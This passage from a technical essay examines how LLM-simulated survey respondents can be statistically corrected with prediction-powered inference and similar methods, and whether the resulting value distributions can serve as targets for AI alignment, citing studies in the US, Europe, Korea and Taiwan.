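With λ = 1, the estimated share for "never" is negative because its simulated share is 4 points lower in the profile file than in the human sample, and only 3% of the sample gave that answer. A smaller λ makes negative shares less likely, but they can still occur. If nobody in the sample chose an option and its simulated share is lower in the file than in the sample, any positive λ gives a negative share.

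The usual repair is to replace the estimate with the closest set of valid shares. *Projection onto the probability simplex* (2013) gives a fast algorithm for this. It shifts every share by the same amount and sets any that are still negative to zero, with the shift chosen so that the total is 100%. In the example, "never" becomes 0 and the other three shares fall by a third of a point each, to 49.7%, 32.7% and 17.7%. *Optimal Estimation of Discrete Multiview Distributions under Heteroskedastic Multinomial Sampling* (2026) proves that this step never increases the total squared error. The true distribution is a valid set of shares, so moving to the closest valid set can't move the estimate away from it. If the true shares were 51%, 31%, 16% and 2%, the squared error would fall from 18 to 11.

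The repaired shares are slightly biased, because removing negative values makes rare answers look a little too common on average. A share of zero also doesn't prove that nobody holds a view. Even if none of 100 randomly sampled people pick a particular answer, up to 3% of the population might.

### How close a human sample comes

A common measure of the difference between two distributions is the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two to match:

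TV = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|.

For a random sample, the typical error of each share is about 0.8 standard errors. With four equally likely answers and 100 people, each share has a standard error of 4.3 points and is off by about 3.5 points on average. Adding the four errors and halving the total gives about 7%. The same calculation for other questions gives:

| Equally likely answers | Distance with 100 people (%) | Distance with 1,000 people (%) |
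|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 3.8 |

A language model whose answers matched the population perfectly would still appear to be 6.9% off when an auditor compared it with a sample of 100 people on a four-option question, and 12% off on a ten-point scale. Simulated answers would reduce this noise only slightly. If they increased the effective sample size by 10%, the 6.9% error would fall to 6.6%.

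### Learning the correction from other questions

Some researchers use human answers to other questions to adjust a model's whole distribution of answers. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 language models on 92 questions from three surveys. If a model gave 60% to an answer that 25% of people chose, that pair of numbers became one training example for a regression. The regression then adjusted the model's share for each answer on new questions, and the researchers rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

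They scored each distribution out of 100, taking into account how far answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones. Calibration improved the score in 95% of the combinations of survey, model and method, by 16 points on average. One to ten human distributions were usually enough for most of the benefit.

Such a small requirement is suspicious. On the World Values Survey questions, with no demographic information in the prompt, nine of the 15 main combinations of model and method had the same score, 80.3. This would happen if the regression gave every option an equal share regardless of the model's answer. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from flattening overconfident answers, not from better information about what people think. When the researchers asked the models to state percentages, the average score was already about 80 without calibration, and calibration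 added only about 5 points.

The benefits were also uneven. In the survey about science and health, the average score over five models rose from 73 to 84 for South America and from 70 to 81 for Central Africa, but fell from 86 to 83 for Australia and New Zealand. The regression was the same for every group, so it lowered some scores that were already high.

Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, ask the model the same question several times and use all its answers as inputs to the correction, because the spread of these answers may contain information that their average doesn't. In an artificial test where the true answer depended partly on how ambiguous the question was, using all eight answers gave about half the squared error of using their average and a quarter of that of using one answer. When ambiguity didn't matter, the average did just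 as well.

On two real surveys, this method reduced the error in predicting individuals' answers by about a quarter compared with the uncorrected model. The uncorrected model is a weak baseline, and neither kind of calibration has PPI's guarantee for a new question. A developer could use the calibrated answers as the predictions in PPI, but would still need a human sample for that question.

### One correction for many groups

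Suppose a developer corrects the national figure and then shifts every simulated answer by the same amount, to get estimates for groups as well. If group g has a true share θ_g and the simulation's error for it is e_g, its simulated share is θ_g + e_g. The overall correction subtracts the population's average error, ē, which leaves

θ_g + (e_g − ē).

Each group keeps its own error minus the average error. The correction works perfectly for a group with an average error, but it makes matters worse for any group whose error is less than half the average or in the opposite direction. An invented population with three groups shows how badly a minority can fare:

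| Group | Share of population (%) | Error before correction (points) | Error after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +15 | +5.5 |
| B | 30 | +5 | −4.5 |
| C | 10 | −10 | −19.5 |

The average error falls from 9.5 points to zero, but the error for the smallest group almost doubles. The same shift applies to every group, so the differences between groups don't change, including any that the model exaggerates.

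Krsteski and colleagues tested a single correction on seven overlapping groups in their diet survey. They used models fine-tuned on an earlier round and 100 human answers, and shifted all the simulated answers to match the corrected average:

| Group | Error before (%) | Error after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Men | 13.9 | 8.7 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 5.8 | 3.5 |
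| Mexican American | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| Income $35,000–$44,999 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| Income $100,000 and over | 8.3 | 5.5 |

Six groups improved, but the error for women rose by 58%. This may be because the original errors for men and women were in opposite directions, although the figures give only the size of each error. If the directions were opposite, the average error would be about 4.4%, and subtracting it would leave errors of about 9% for both. If the directions were the same, both errors would fall below 5%. The measured errors are closer to the first case.

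The test is fairly reassuring about groups that resemble the population as a whole, but its smallest group had more than 700 members and its question was about food. Krsteski and colleagues warn that correction can move estimates for minorities towards the majority's pattern when the human data are sparse or unrepresentative.

### People needed for 20 groups

The straightforward solution is to apply PPI to each group separately, using its own members' answers. The weight λ can still be estimated from the whole sample rather than from a handful of people. But the precision of each group's estimate depends on how many of its members answered.

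A sample of 100 people divided evenly among 20 groups has five people in each, and a margin of error of about 44 points on an evenly divided question. Useful estimates require far more:

| Margin of error per group (points) | People per group | People for 20 groups | With a 10% gain from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 1,920 | 1,750 |
| 5 | 384 | 7,680 | 6,980 |
| 3 | 1,067 | 21,340 | 19,400 |

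A margin of 10 points is about the widest usable for most purposes, and if two groups each have that margin, the difference between them has a margin of 14 points. At $40 per interview, 1,920 people would cost about $77,000. The table applies only if the developer can recruit equal numbers from each group. An ordinary random sample would need about 9,600 interviews to reach 96 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population.

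A developer who can't afford this can pool information across groups. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, first correct each group's estimate with PPI and then move it partway towards the model's prediction for that group. They choose how far to move it by minimising the estimated average error across all groups. Statisticians have long used similar methods, called small area estimation, to produce figures for places with few survey respondents.

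Suppose each of the 20 groups has 25 respondents, so that its human estimate has a standard error of 10 points, and the simulation is typically wrong by 8 points. The best weighted average of the two is 39% human estimate and 61% simulation. Its typical error is about 6 points, the same as that of a human sample with 64 respondents per group.

This improvement holds only on average. If the simulation is wrong by 25 points for one group, the combined estimate is biased by about 15 points for that group, and the noisy human estimate would have been better. Emmenegger and colleagues point out that shrinkage can leave a single estimate without a valid confidence interval even as it reduces the average error. This is a serious drawback for a value target, because the estimates get worse for the groups the model simulates least accurately.

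### Combinations of values

Correct shares for every question and every group don't determine which answers go together. If half of a population supports assisted dying and half supports higher taxes, the same people may support both, or nobody may support both. The shares for each question on its own are marginal distributions, and the shares for each combination of answers form the joint distribution.

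Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure of whether simulated people resemble real ones across a whole questionnaire. For yes-or-no questions, the distance between two respondents is the share of questions they answer differently. Suppose four people answer four questions, and four simulated respondents give the answers yes-yes-no-no, no-no-yes-yes, yes-no-yes-no and no-yes-no-yes:

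| Person's answers | Distance to nearest other person | Distance to nearest simulated respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| No, no, no, no | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| No, no, no, yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Two of the people have no close simulated counterpart, but comparing shares would not reveal this, because every question has 50% yes answers in both sets. The respondent coverage gap focuses on the people who are hardest to match. It uses each person's distance to the nearest simulated respondent and to the nearest other person, and divides the 95th percentile of the first set of distances by that of the second. With only four people, one can use the largest distances instead, which gives 0.50/0.25 = 2. A value of 1 means the simulated respondents cover the population as well as another human sample would.

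The researchers used 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the American National Election Studies. Six language models answered them one at a time, given up to eight characteristics and a few of the simulated person's earlier answers. For comparison, the researchers also generated respondents without a language model, either by drawing every answer independently in the human proportions or with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that also reproduces how answers to each pair of questions are related:

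| Source of respondents | Coverage gap, World Values Survey | Coverage gap, election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Same models, each question's shares matched | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, which combine answers at random. Matching the shares for each question brought the models' gaps below that of the independent draws, so their combinations contain some real information, but less than the copula's. This was still true with stronger models and with a full history of earlier answers. With 10,000 simulated respondents per group instead of 100, the three models tested still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey.

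The comparison gives the copula an advantage, because the researchers fitted it to the same people they used for scoring. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) avoided this by using separate respondents for fitting and scoring, all from a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. On their overall score for preserving the survey's structure, the copula reached 0.82 and the best of 37 language models 0.81, while the real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89. So a developer with a few hundred complete questionnaires may not need a language model to reproduce the combinations of answers.

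### Simulated ideologues

The opinions of simulated people are often too consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated and real answers in three US surveys. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated people as among real ones. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. Simulated people tend to follow a party line, while most real people form their opinions issue by issue. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most recent and capable model in the study, had the most extreme results.

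The same tendency appears outside the US. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, had two models answer 15 attitude questions for 14,000 real respondents in 28 European countries. They calculated how many independent dimensions the answers had, from 1, if a single underlying attitude determined every answer, to 15, if the answers to different questions were all unrelated. People's answers had nearly ten dimensions and the models' had about five.

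Forecasting from a profile leaves out individual differences, but that can't fully explain these results. The profiles accounted for about 19% of the variation in people's answers, so perfect forecasts would have had about 19% of the human variance. In the models' answers, the profiles produced variance equal to 47% and 62% of the human variance, so the models exaggerated what a person's profile implies.

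Correcting one question at a time doesn't fix the correlations between questions. After Bang and colleagues matched every simulated distribution to the human one, correlations between unrelated topics in one survey were still 1.5 times as strong as in the human data with one model and 2.4 times as strong with another. Making the answers more random weakens the correlations, but the simulated people then contradict themselves when asked again. With one model, the usual remedies reduced the consistency of repeated answers to between 33% and 59% of the human level.

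The researchers' own solution gives each simulated person stable quirks, such as a low interest in politics or more liberal views on crime than others in the same party. When they compared methods at the same level of consistency, this one reproduced human correlations best in all six combinations of survey and model. Its errors were still larger than the differences between two human samples.

### Learning combinations from complete questionnaires

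PPI can directly correct an estimate of how many people hold a combination of values. For example, the share who support both assisted dying and higher taxes is an average in which each person counts as 1 if they support both and 0 otherwise. But twenty yes-or-no questions have 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets of answers, so a developer could correct the pairs but not the complete distribution.

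The same people also have to answer both questions in a pair. In the $4 million programme described earlier, 100 surveys with different respondents covered 2,000 questions, so the same people answered both questions in only 19,000 of nearly two million pairs, or about 1%. A developer interested in combinations should give fewer people longer questionnaires, or at least ask a common set of core questions in every survey.

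*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) trains a simulator on complete questionnaires. One model learns how often people choose each answer, and another learns to fill in a questionnaire while taking its earlier answers into account. The researchers then generate many complete questionnaires and select among them so that the share giving each answer matches the first model's estimate. If too many questionnaires support tradition, for example, those questionnaires get a lower weight. The researchers never change individual answers, so each questionnaire keeps its original combination of answers.

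They tested this on questions about personal values from the European Social Survey, training on 1,000 people's questionnaires and testing on different questions. Compared with training on single questions, the method reduced the error in combinations of answers from 0.042 to 0.022, where 0 is a perfect match, without increasing the error for single questions. This is promising because 1,000 questionnaires are affordable. However, the combinations were small sets of closely related questions, so the test is only weak evidence about whether the method can reproduce the link between, say, religious belief and views on taxation.

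### Three kinds of accuracy from 74 people

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and PPI with a very small human sample. They used a South Korean survey from 2020 in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 true and false claims about Covid. The researchers kept 74 people as a pilot sample and tried to reproduce the answers of the other 1,392. They summarised each person by how much higher they rated true claims than false ones, and measured three things:

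- Structural fidelity is how well the simulation reproduces the relationships between this score and 12 characteristics, such as age and political orientation (1 is perfect).
- Marginal fidelity is how close the simulated distribution of scores is to the real one (an error of 0 is perfect).
- Individual fidelity is the correlation between each person's real and simulated scores.

| Method | Structural fidelity | Distribution error | Individual correlation |
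|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with all claims | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt with one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| All claims, plus five people's answers | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| One claim at a time, plus five people's answers | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned to write answers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned to choose among fixed answers | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Adding examples to the prompt made the distribution more accurate but the relationships less accurate. The best fine-tuned model scored highest on all three measures, although only its lead on the distribution was clearly larger than chance. These results come from one pilot sample and one training run.

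PPI isn't in the table because the researchers used it only to correct average ratings. Its estimates for the false claims were between 2.11 and 2.12 for all four prompting methods, compared with a true average of 2.04. The uncorrected estimates had ranged from 1.77 to 2.06. Correction greatly improved the worst estimate and slightly worsened the other three. The corrected figures evidently came almost entirely from the 74 people's ratings, which happened to be a little high. This isn't a strong argument against correction, because nobody could have known beforehand which simulations to leave uncorrected. The study didn't test the version of PPI for regressions, which could have corrected the relationships directly.

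The best model did much worse within some groups. Its structural fidelity was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.65. A developer who checked only the overall figure would have missed this.

### Alignment uses that need joint distributions

The usual form of distributional pluralism compares answers one question at a time, so it requires only marginal distributions. The developer can correct the simulated answers to each question separately and ignore how answers combine across questions.

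Combinations of values matter when a developer wants to know how many people a system suits across several questions. Suppose a model gives the majority's answer to ten moral questions, and 80% of people agree with each answer. The model suits 80% of the population on all ten questions if the same people agree every time, but only 11% if agreement on each question is unrelated to agreement on the others. If simulated people's opinions were more strongly correlated than real people's, the developer would overestimate the share of people the model suits on all ten.

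Simulated deliberation, as in Leike's proposal, also depends on joint distributions. People often reach compromises because they disagree on one issue and agree on another. A simulated assembly of ideologues would have fewer such overlaps, so it might split into two blocs where real citizens would form a majority. Joint distributions matter for simulated votes on packages of rules too, because someone may accept a rule they dislike in return for one they care about.

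A steerable model that represents a kind of person throughout a conversation needs the joint distribution of that group's answers, which shows how often different answers occur together. For example, a model that answers as a religious voter should sometimes combine strong faith with support for assisted dying, as some real believers do. If it draws each answer separately, using only the share of the group that gives each answer, it will produce such combinations too often or too rarely and may contradict itself from one question to the next. For this use, a few hundred people who each answer the whole questionnaire are more useful than thousands who each answer one question.

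## New questions, other countries and later dates

Simulated answers are most attractive where nobody has surveyed people yet. But correcting them requires human answers, so a developer who has none must reuse a correction made for an older question, another country, an earlier year or a previous model.

Suppose a simulation overstated support for a policy by 10 points in one setting, and the developer subtracts 10 points from the simulated share in another. The result is right only if the simulation is 10 points too high there too. What this requires depends on what has changed:

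- If the question is new, the model's error on it must resemble its errors on the old questions. Errors on two questions rarely match exactly, so the available methods assume only that the new question comes from the same pool as many old ones.
- If the country is new, the model's average error for people with a given profile must be the same in both countries. The developer can then weight for differences in the mix of profiles.
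- If the date is later, public opinion must have stayed the same, because an unchanged model with an unchanged prompt keeps giving the same answers.
- If the model is new, its average error must equal the old model's.

Carrying a correction forward in time with the same model only reproduces the earlier survey result, so it is pointless even when the estimate is accurate. For example, if last year's survey found 47% and the simulation gave 57%, the correction is −10 points. The same model gives 57% again this year, and subtracting 10 points gives 47% again.

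### Counting only some of the simulated answers

The method of Huang and colleagues gives a confidence interval for a new question without any human answers to it. As the first section explained, it uses old questions with known human results to choose k, the number of simulated answers to count. If the first k answers to a question give a simulated share s, the interval is

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)) × √(C/k).

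The factor C widens the usual interval. Without it, an interval around a biased simulation can fall short of 95% coverage at every k. The researchers find the largest k at which the widened intervals still contain enough of the old human results, then simulate k answers to the new question and build the same kind of interval.

An interval from k simulated answers, widened in this way, is as wide as an ordinary interval from k/C people. The researchers therefore treat the model as equivalent to k/C human respondents. This number depends mainly on the model's largest errors. For evenly divided questions, a model with errors below 10 points on 95% of questions is equivalent to roughly 96 people, and one with errors up to 20 points to roughly 24.

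Huang and colleagues tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from OpinionQA and 412 school maths questions, where the models had to simulate pupils. GPT-4o did best on the opinion questions and was worth about 58 people, while the newer GPT-5 mini did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every model was worth about 20 people or fewer on the maths questions. When the researchers chose k using some of the questions and tested it on the rest, the intervals missed about as often as intended, or less often.

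A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly divided question. The earlier example of a $40 survey with 20 questions works out to $2 per answer, so asking 58 real people one question would cost $116. The method is therefore most useful when a developer has thousands of questions or can't reach the population.

The guarantee is weaker when there are fewer old questions. With large human samples, coverage is provably at least 95% minus √(2/m), where m is the number of old questions. This gives a minimum of 81% for 100 questions and about 90% for 1,000, though coverage in the tests was higher. Coverage is also an average over questions, so if 4% of the questions in the pool concern religion, the intervals could miss the true value on all of them and still meet the 95% target.

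The most demanding assumption is that the old and new questions are random draws from the same pool. If a developer chose k using the opinion questions and then used it for maths questions, the intervals would be about 40% too narrow. Questions about whether to report a colleague or how to divide an inheritance may differ from Pew's questions in the same way. Developers can make the assumption true by listing all the questions they care about and asking people a random selection of them.

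### Dividing interviews among new questions

A developer who can afford some interviews has to decide how many to spend on each question. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* bases this decision on how much uncertainty remains after tuned PPI has made the best use of the simulated answers. For question q, this difficulty is

A_q = Var(Y − λf) = Var(Y)(1 − ρ²),

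and the variance of the estimate from n_q people is A_q/n_q. (The second equality holds if the best λ is between 0 and 1, the range the researchers allow.) For a fixed budget, the total squared error is smallest when

n_q ∝ √(w_q A_q / c_q),

where w_q is the question's importance and c_q is the cost of an answer.

Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 answers to two equally important questions that both divide people evenly. The simulation's answers have no correlation with human answers on the first question (A = 0.25) and a correlation of 0.8 on the second (A = 0.09). The square roots of A are 0.5 and 0.3, so the developer should collect 625 answers to the first question and 375 to the second. This reduces the total squared error by about 6% compared with an equal split.

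Nobody knows A_q before asking people, so the researchers predict it from the wording. A language model converts each question and its answer options into a long list of numbers that represent their meaning. A regression on old questions then learns how these numbers relate to difficulty. The researchers tested this on 68 questions from Twin-2K-500, with answers simulated by GPT-4o, and on 133 from a 2024 US election survey, with answers simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash:

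| | Twin-2K-500 | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual difficulty | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Reduction in squared error with an equal split (%) | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Reduction using predicted difficulty (%) | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Reduction if difficulty were known (%) | 14.5 | 17.1 |

All the reductions are relative to splitting interviews equally between questions and using human answers alone. Most of the improvement came from moving interviews between questions, and the simulation seems to have contributed little to this reallocation. In Twin-2K-500, the average difficulty was 0.106 and the variance of the human answers was 0.110, so questions were hard mainly because people disagreed about them. In the two-question example, a more realistic correlation of 0.3 would change the split to 512 and 488 and reduce the error by less than 0.1%.

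Survey statisticians have known since 1934 that they should collect more data where answers vary more, and a developer can follow this rule without a language model. The researchers report that their method did better than this rule. In the election survey, some of the gain must also come from the importance weights, which the equal split ignored.

The best λ was zero for 26 of the 68 questions and 40 of the 133. In the election survey, these were often questions about Ukraine, Gaza or the presidential vote, on which the model gave the same answer for nearly every respondent. Questions about contested values may well have the same problem.

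Predictions of difficulty transfer fairly well. A regression trained on the election survey reduced the squared error in Twin-2K-500 by 9.6%, although the subjects and the simulating model were different. Piloting each question on ten people instead used up a third of the interviews and increased the error by 4.6%, because ten answers give a poor estimate of difficulty.

This kind of plan works best when different people answer different questions, so it conflicts with estimating joint distributions.

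### Tests in South Korea and Taiwan

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, tested several of these transfers on a national survey of media use. About 8,000 simulated Koreans answered for each of two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and K-EXAONE, an open model from the Korean company LG. Across eight yes-or-no questions, the average error for 2024 was 17.0 points with Gemini and 13.8 with EXAONE. The table compares the same simulated answers with the surveys of 2024 and 2025:

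| | Generative AI use | Short-video use |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2024 (%) | 13.7 | 69.6 |
| Survey, 2025 (%) | 31.6 | 86.5 |
| Gemini's error against 2024 (points) | +26.2 | −40.0 |
| Gemini's error against 2025 (points) | +7.3 | −58.0 |
| EXAONE's error against 2024 (points) | +23.4 | −12.5 |
| EXAONE's error against 2025 (points) | +4.9 | −29.8 |

Subtracting Gemini's 2024 error on generative AI from its answers would have made them about 19 points too low for 2025. Applying one model's correction to another can be just as harmful. Gemini's figure for short videos was 40 points too low, but adding 40 points to EXAONE's figure would have made it 27.5 points too high for 2024.

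The two models also erred differently. Gemini tended to underestimate how much older people used digital services, while EXAONE tended to give too many yes answers. Shifting every group's estimate by the same amount therefore reduced EXAONE's average error for groups defined by sex and age from 15.1 points to 8.4, but Gemini's only from 18.3 to 14.2.

Within a single year, more flexible corrections, which allowed errors to vary with age and sex, reduced the error for age and sex groups to 4.9 points for Gemini and 4.4 for EXAONE with 2,598 real respondents, but those respondents' answers alone gave an error of 3.6 points. The simulations helped only when human data were scarce. With about 80 respondents, the corrected errors were 9.3 and 8.5 points, compared with 10.1 for the better of two simple estimates from the human answers. A stronger method that used only human answers became more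 accurate than the corrected simulations somewhere between 250 and 860 respondents.

Corrections from 2024 reduced the simulations' raw error in 2025, but the corrected simulations still did no better than two simple alternatives. Reusing the 2024 survey results gave an error of 6.7 points, and assigning the 2025 national average to every group gave 12.0.

A small change of wording can effectively create a new question. The Korean survey described short videos with a term that usually refers to subscription streaming. When Kim and Cho replaced it with the names of popular short-video services, the share of Gemini's simulated people who said they watched such videos rose from 32% to 77%. A correction for the original wording would therefore be useless for the new one.

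Media habits change faster than most values, so the results for 2025 probably exaggerate how quickly a correction for values would go out of date. The differences between the models and the effect of wording are more worrying for alignment, because neither depends on rapid social change.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on new questions in Taiwan. Each model was given a person's characteristics and answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey, then predicted the person's answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for always choosing the most common answer and 58% for a statistical model trained on about 960 other respondents.

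Results on individual questions varied widely around this average. On which party would best improve welfare, the language models averaged 67% and the statistical model 66%. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, the figures were 23% and 56%. The language models did worst on this question, which depended most on local knowledge because it is the central division in Taiwanese politics and has no close Western equivalent. Safety training may also have made them reluctant to choose a side.

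The prompts also contained the population's answer shares for the questions the models had to predict. The test therefore measures how well models can tell individuals apart when a survey already exists, but not whether they could estimate those shares in a country without one.

### When the model has seen the old results

Published survey results may be in a model's training data, which would violate the no-leakage condition of Ludwig and his co-authors. The harm depends on how the developer uses the simulated answers.

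Leakage is most harmful when a developer judges the model by its performance on old questions, as in ordinary validation and the method of Huang and colleagues. Suppose a model has memorized many old results, so that its errors are below 8 points on 95% of old questions but below 16 points on 95% of new ones. Judged on the old questions, the model seems as accurate as a survey of about 150 people, but on new questions it is only as accurate as a survey of about 38. If the errors are normally distributed, 95% intervals based on the old questions would contain the true share for only about 67% of new questions.

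A difference this large is plausible. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a test by Morris and colleagues in which a simulation was within about 4 points on a frequently polled question but missed by 9.8 to 18.2 points on new questions about immigration. The new questions may also have been harder, so memory may not be the only reason for the larger errors. A better test would compare similar questions, some with results published before the model's training data ends and some with results published after.

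Leakage matters less with PPI. Memorising only the national result doesn't help a model predict who will say yes, so the gain in precision stays the same. But if the model has memorised results for particular groups, it predicts individuals better, and the gain on old questions overstates the gain on new ones.

Suppose the correlation between simulated and human answers is 0.3 on old questions but 0.17 on new ones. A developer who expects a gain of 10% might interview 910 people instead of 1,000. The actual gain would be 3%, so the estimate would be as precise as one from about 937 people. The confidence interval would be roughly 3% wider than planned but still valid.

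### Trust, correct or walk away

Tigre and Souto propose a procedure for deciding what to do with simulated respondents. It first distinguishes simulating the wrong people from simulating the right people but getting their answers wrong.

Suppose half of a population is young, but 70% of the simulated people are. In reality, 60% of young people and 40% of older people support a policy, so overall support is 50%. The model's figures are 70% for young people and 50% for older people, which makes simulated support 64%. Weighting by age would lower this to 60%, removing the 4 points of error caused by the wrong mix of ages but leaving the 10 caused by wrong answers.

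The procedure has three possible outcomes:

- Trust means using the simulation as it is. It requires human answers to the target question that the developer has kept out of any adjustment of the model.
- Correct means using human answers to adjust the estimate. It also requires a complete list of the people invited to take part and a record of who responded. Everybody must have had some chance of responding, and whether they responded must not depend on their answers once the developer has accounted for their recorded characteristics.
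- Walk away means not using the simulation, because it has failed a test or the data for a correction don't exist.

The tests check whether the simulated profiles overlap with the real population, whether the simulated answers match human answers within groups, and whether different models agree. Passing them isn't enough to justify trusting the simulated answers without human answers. A pass applies only to the family of questions, model version, prompt, population and date tested.

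Tigre and Souto tested their correction, a doubly robust estimator, on artificial data. When people's chance of responding depended only on their recorded characteristics, and at least one of the estimator's two parts was right, the estimates had little bias, although in some tests the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. The intervals almost never contained the true value when the chance of responding depended on people's answers.

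For values, this procedure would mainly prevent mistakes. A developer who uses a good census file already has roughly the right mix of people, so most of the error will come from wrong simulated answers, which only human answers can reveal. A question that nobody has asked people can never qualify for trust, and it can qualify for correction only after the developer has surveyed people. Even then, selective response may rule out correction for politically sensitive questions.

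Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right. In the Korean study, Gemini's and EXAONE's estimates of the share of people who used generative AI in 2024 were within 3 percentage points of each other, but both were more than 20 points too high. Disagreement is more informative because it proves that at least one model is wrong.

### New human answers for each transfer

The table gives rough minimum numbers of new human answers for a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. It assumes random samples and no selective response:

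| What changes | New human answers per question | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | None | About the same as before |
| Question, from a pool that people have partly answered | None | About 13 |
| Question, outside any such pool | About 100 | 10 |
| Date, with an earlier panel to re-interview | About 100 | 8 |
| Date, with no earlier panel | About 100 | 10 |
| Country | About 100 | 10 |

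A developer who switches to a new model doesn't need to interview people again if the existing answers are still current. The developer can run the new model on the profiles of the people who gave those answers and calculate a new correction. The answers should stay unpublished so that later models can't train on them. The 13 points for a new question assume a model that is as informative as a survey of 58 people, as GPT-4o was on opinion questions.

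When a survey question is asked again at a later date, people's earlier answers usually predict their new ones better than simulated answers do. Suppose 1,000 people answered a question last year, and the developer asks a random 100 of them again. Tuned PPI can then use last year's answers in place of simulated ones. If the 100 people's old and new answers correlate at 0.67, which is about the typical reliability of attitude questions, the estimate is as precise as one from about 170 new respondents. The correlation would be lower if many people had really changed their minds.

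In a new country, the usual gain of about 3% on opinion questions would reduce the 100 interviews only to 97.

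## Whether a corrected survey distribution can serve as an alignment target

Even if a developer knew exactly what share of a population gives each answer to each survey question, it would still be unclear whether an AI system should match those shares. A better estimator wouldn't satisfy critics who object to using anybody's survey answers as a target, or those who object only to simulated answers.

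### Survey answers and considered values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that people's preferences are evidence about their values and shouldn't themselves be the target. People construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons in ways that depend on context. Preferences also adapt to what is available. Someone who has never had much freedom may say they don't want more of it, and even a perfectly accurate survey would record this resignation as a value.

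The wording of a question can also cause a survey to measure the wrong kind of preference. In one example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers indicate what they would enjoy, but not whether they think a model should generate these stories once they consider the law and the writers.

A common view can also be wrong. If most raters don't notice anti-semitic tropes in a model's output, a model trained on their judgments will probably cause harm. Estimating the majority's view more precisely would not solve this problem. Zhi-Xuan et al. suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most, or in some cases giving them a veto.

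These arguments are mainly about combining everybody's preferences into one. A distributional target avoids that, because minority answers keep their share, but it leaves the answer each user gets to chance. If 47% of Americans consider abortion morally wrong, a model that matched this share would give that answer to 47% of the users who asked and a different answer to the rest. A user who asked again might get the opposite answer. If 3% of people held an abhorrent view, 3% of the model's answers on the subject would express it.

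Zhi-Xuan et al. would instead align each system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A model held to the standards of a good assistant should inform someone it helps with a hard choice and respect their decision. It doesn't need an opinion drawn at random from the population to do this.

### A public that cannot object

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 papers, reports and products that proposed replacing human participants with language models. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale as a reason, and eight mentioned more diverse data. The researchers accept that better models may overcome practical faults such as invented facts or poor simulation of minorities. They think other problems would remain even with perfect accuracy, because replacing participants conflicts with the values of representation,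 understanding and inclusion.

Representation, in their sense, requires a process that responds to people's interests as these change. Understanding requires researchers to imagine themselves in a participant's place, which they can do only in a very limited way with a language model. Inclusion requires giving participants some power, such as the ability to withhold their data, complain, drop out or report an unethical project to a regulator. Simulated participants can do none of this, so the developer keeps that power. Agnew and his co-authors find this especially troubling when developers simulate marginalised groups to make up for having excluded them.

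Many of the people whose writing models learn from never agreed to this or even knew about it, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. Their writing could be seen as a contribution from the public, but writing a forum post ten years ago is very different from taking part in a decision about how an AI system should behave.

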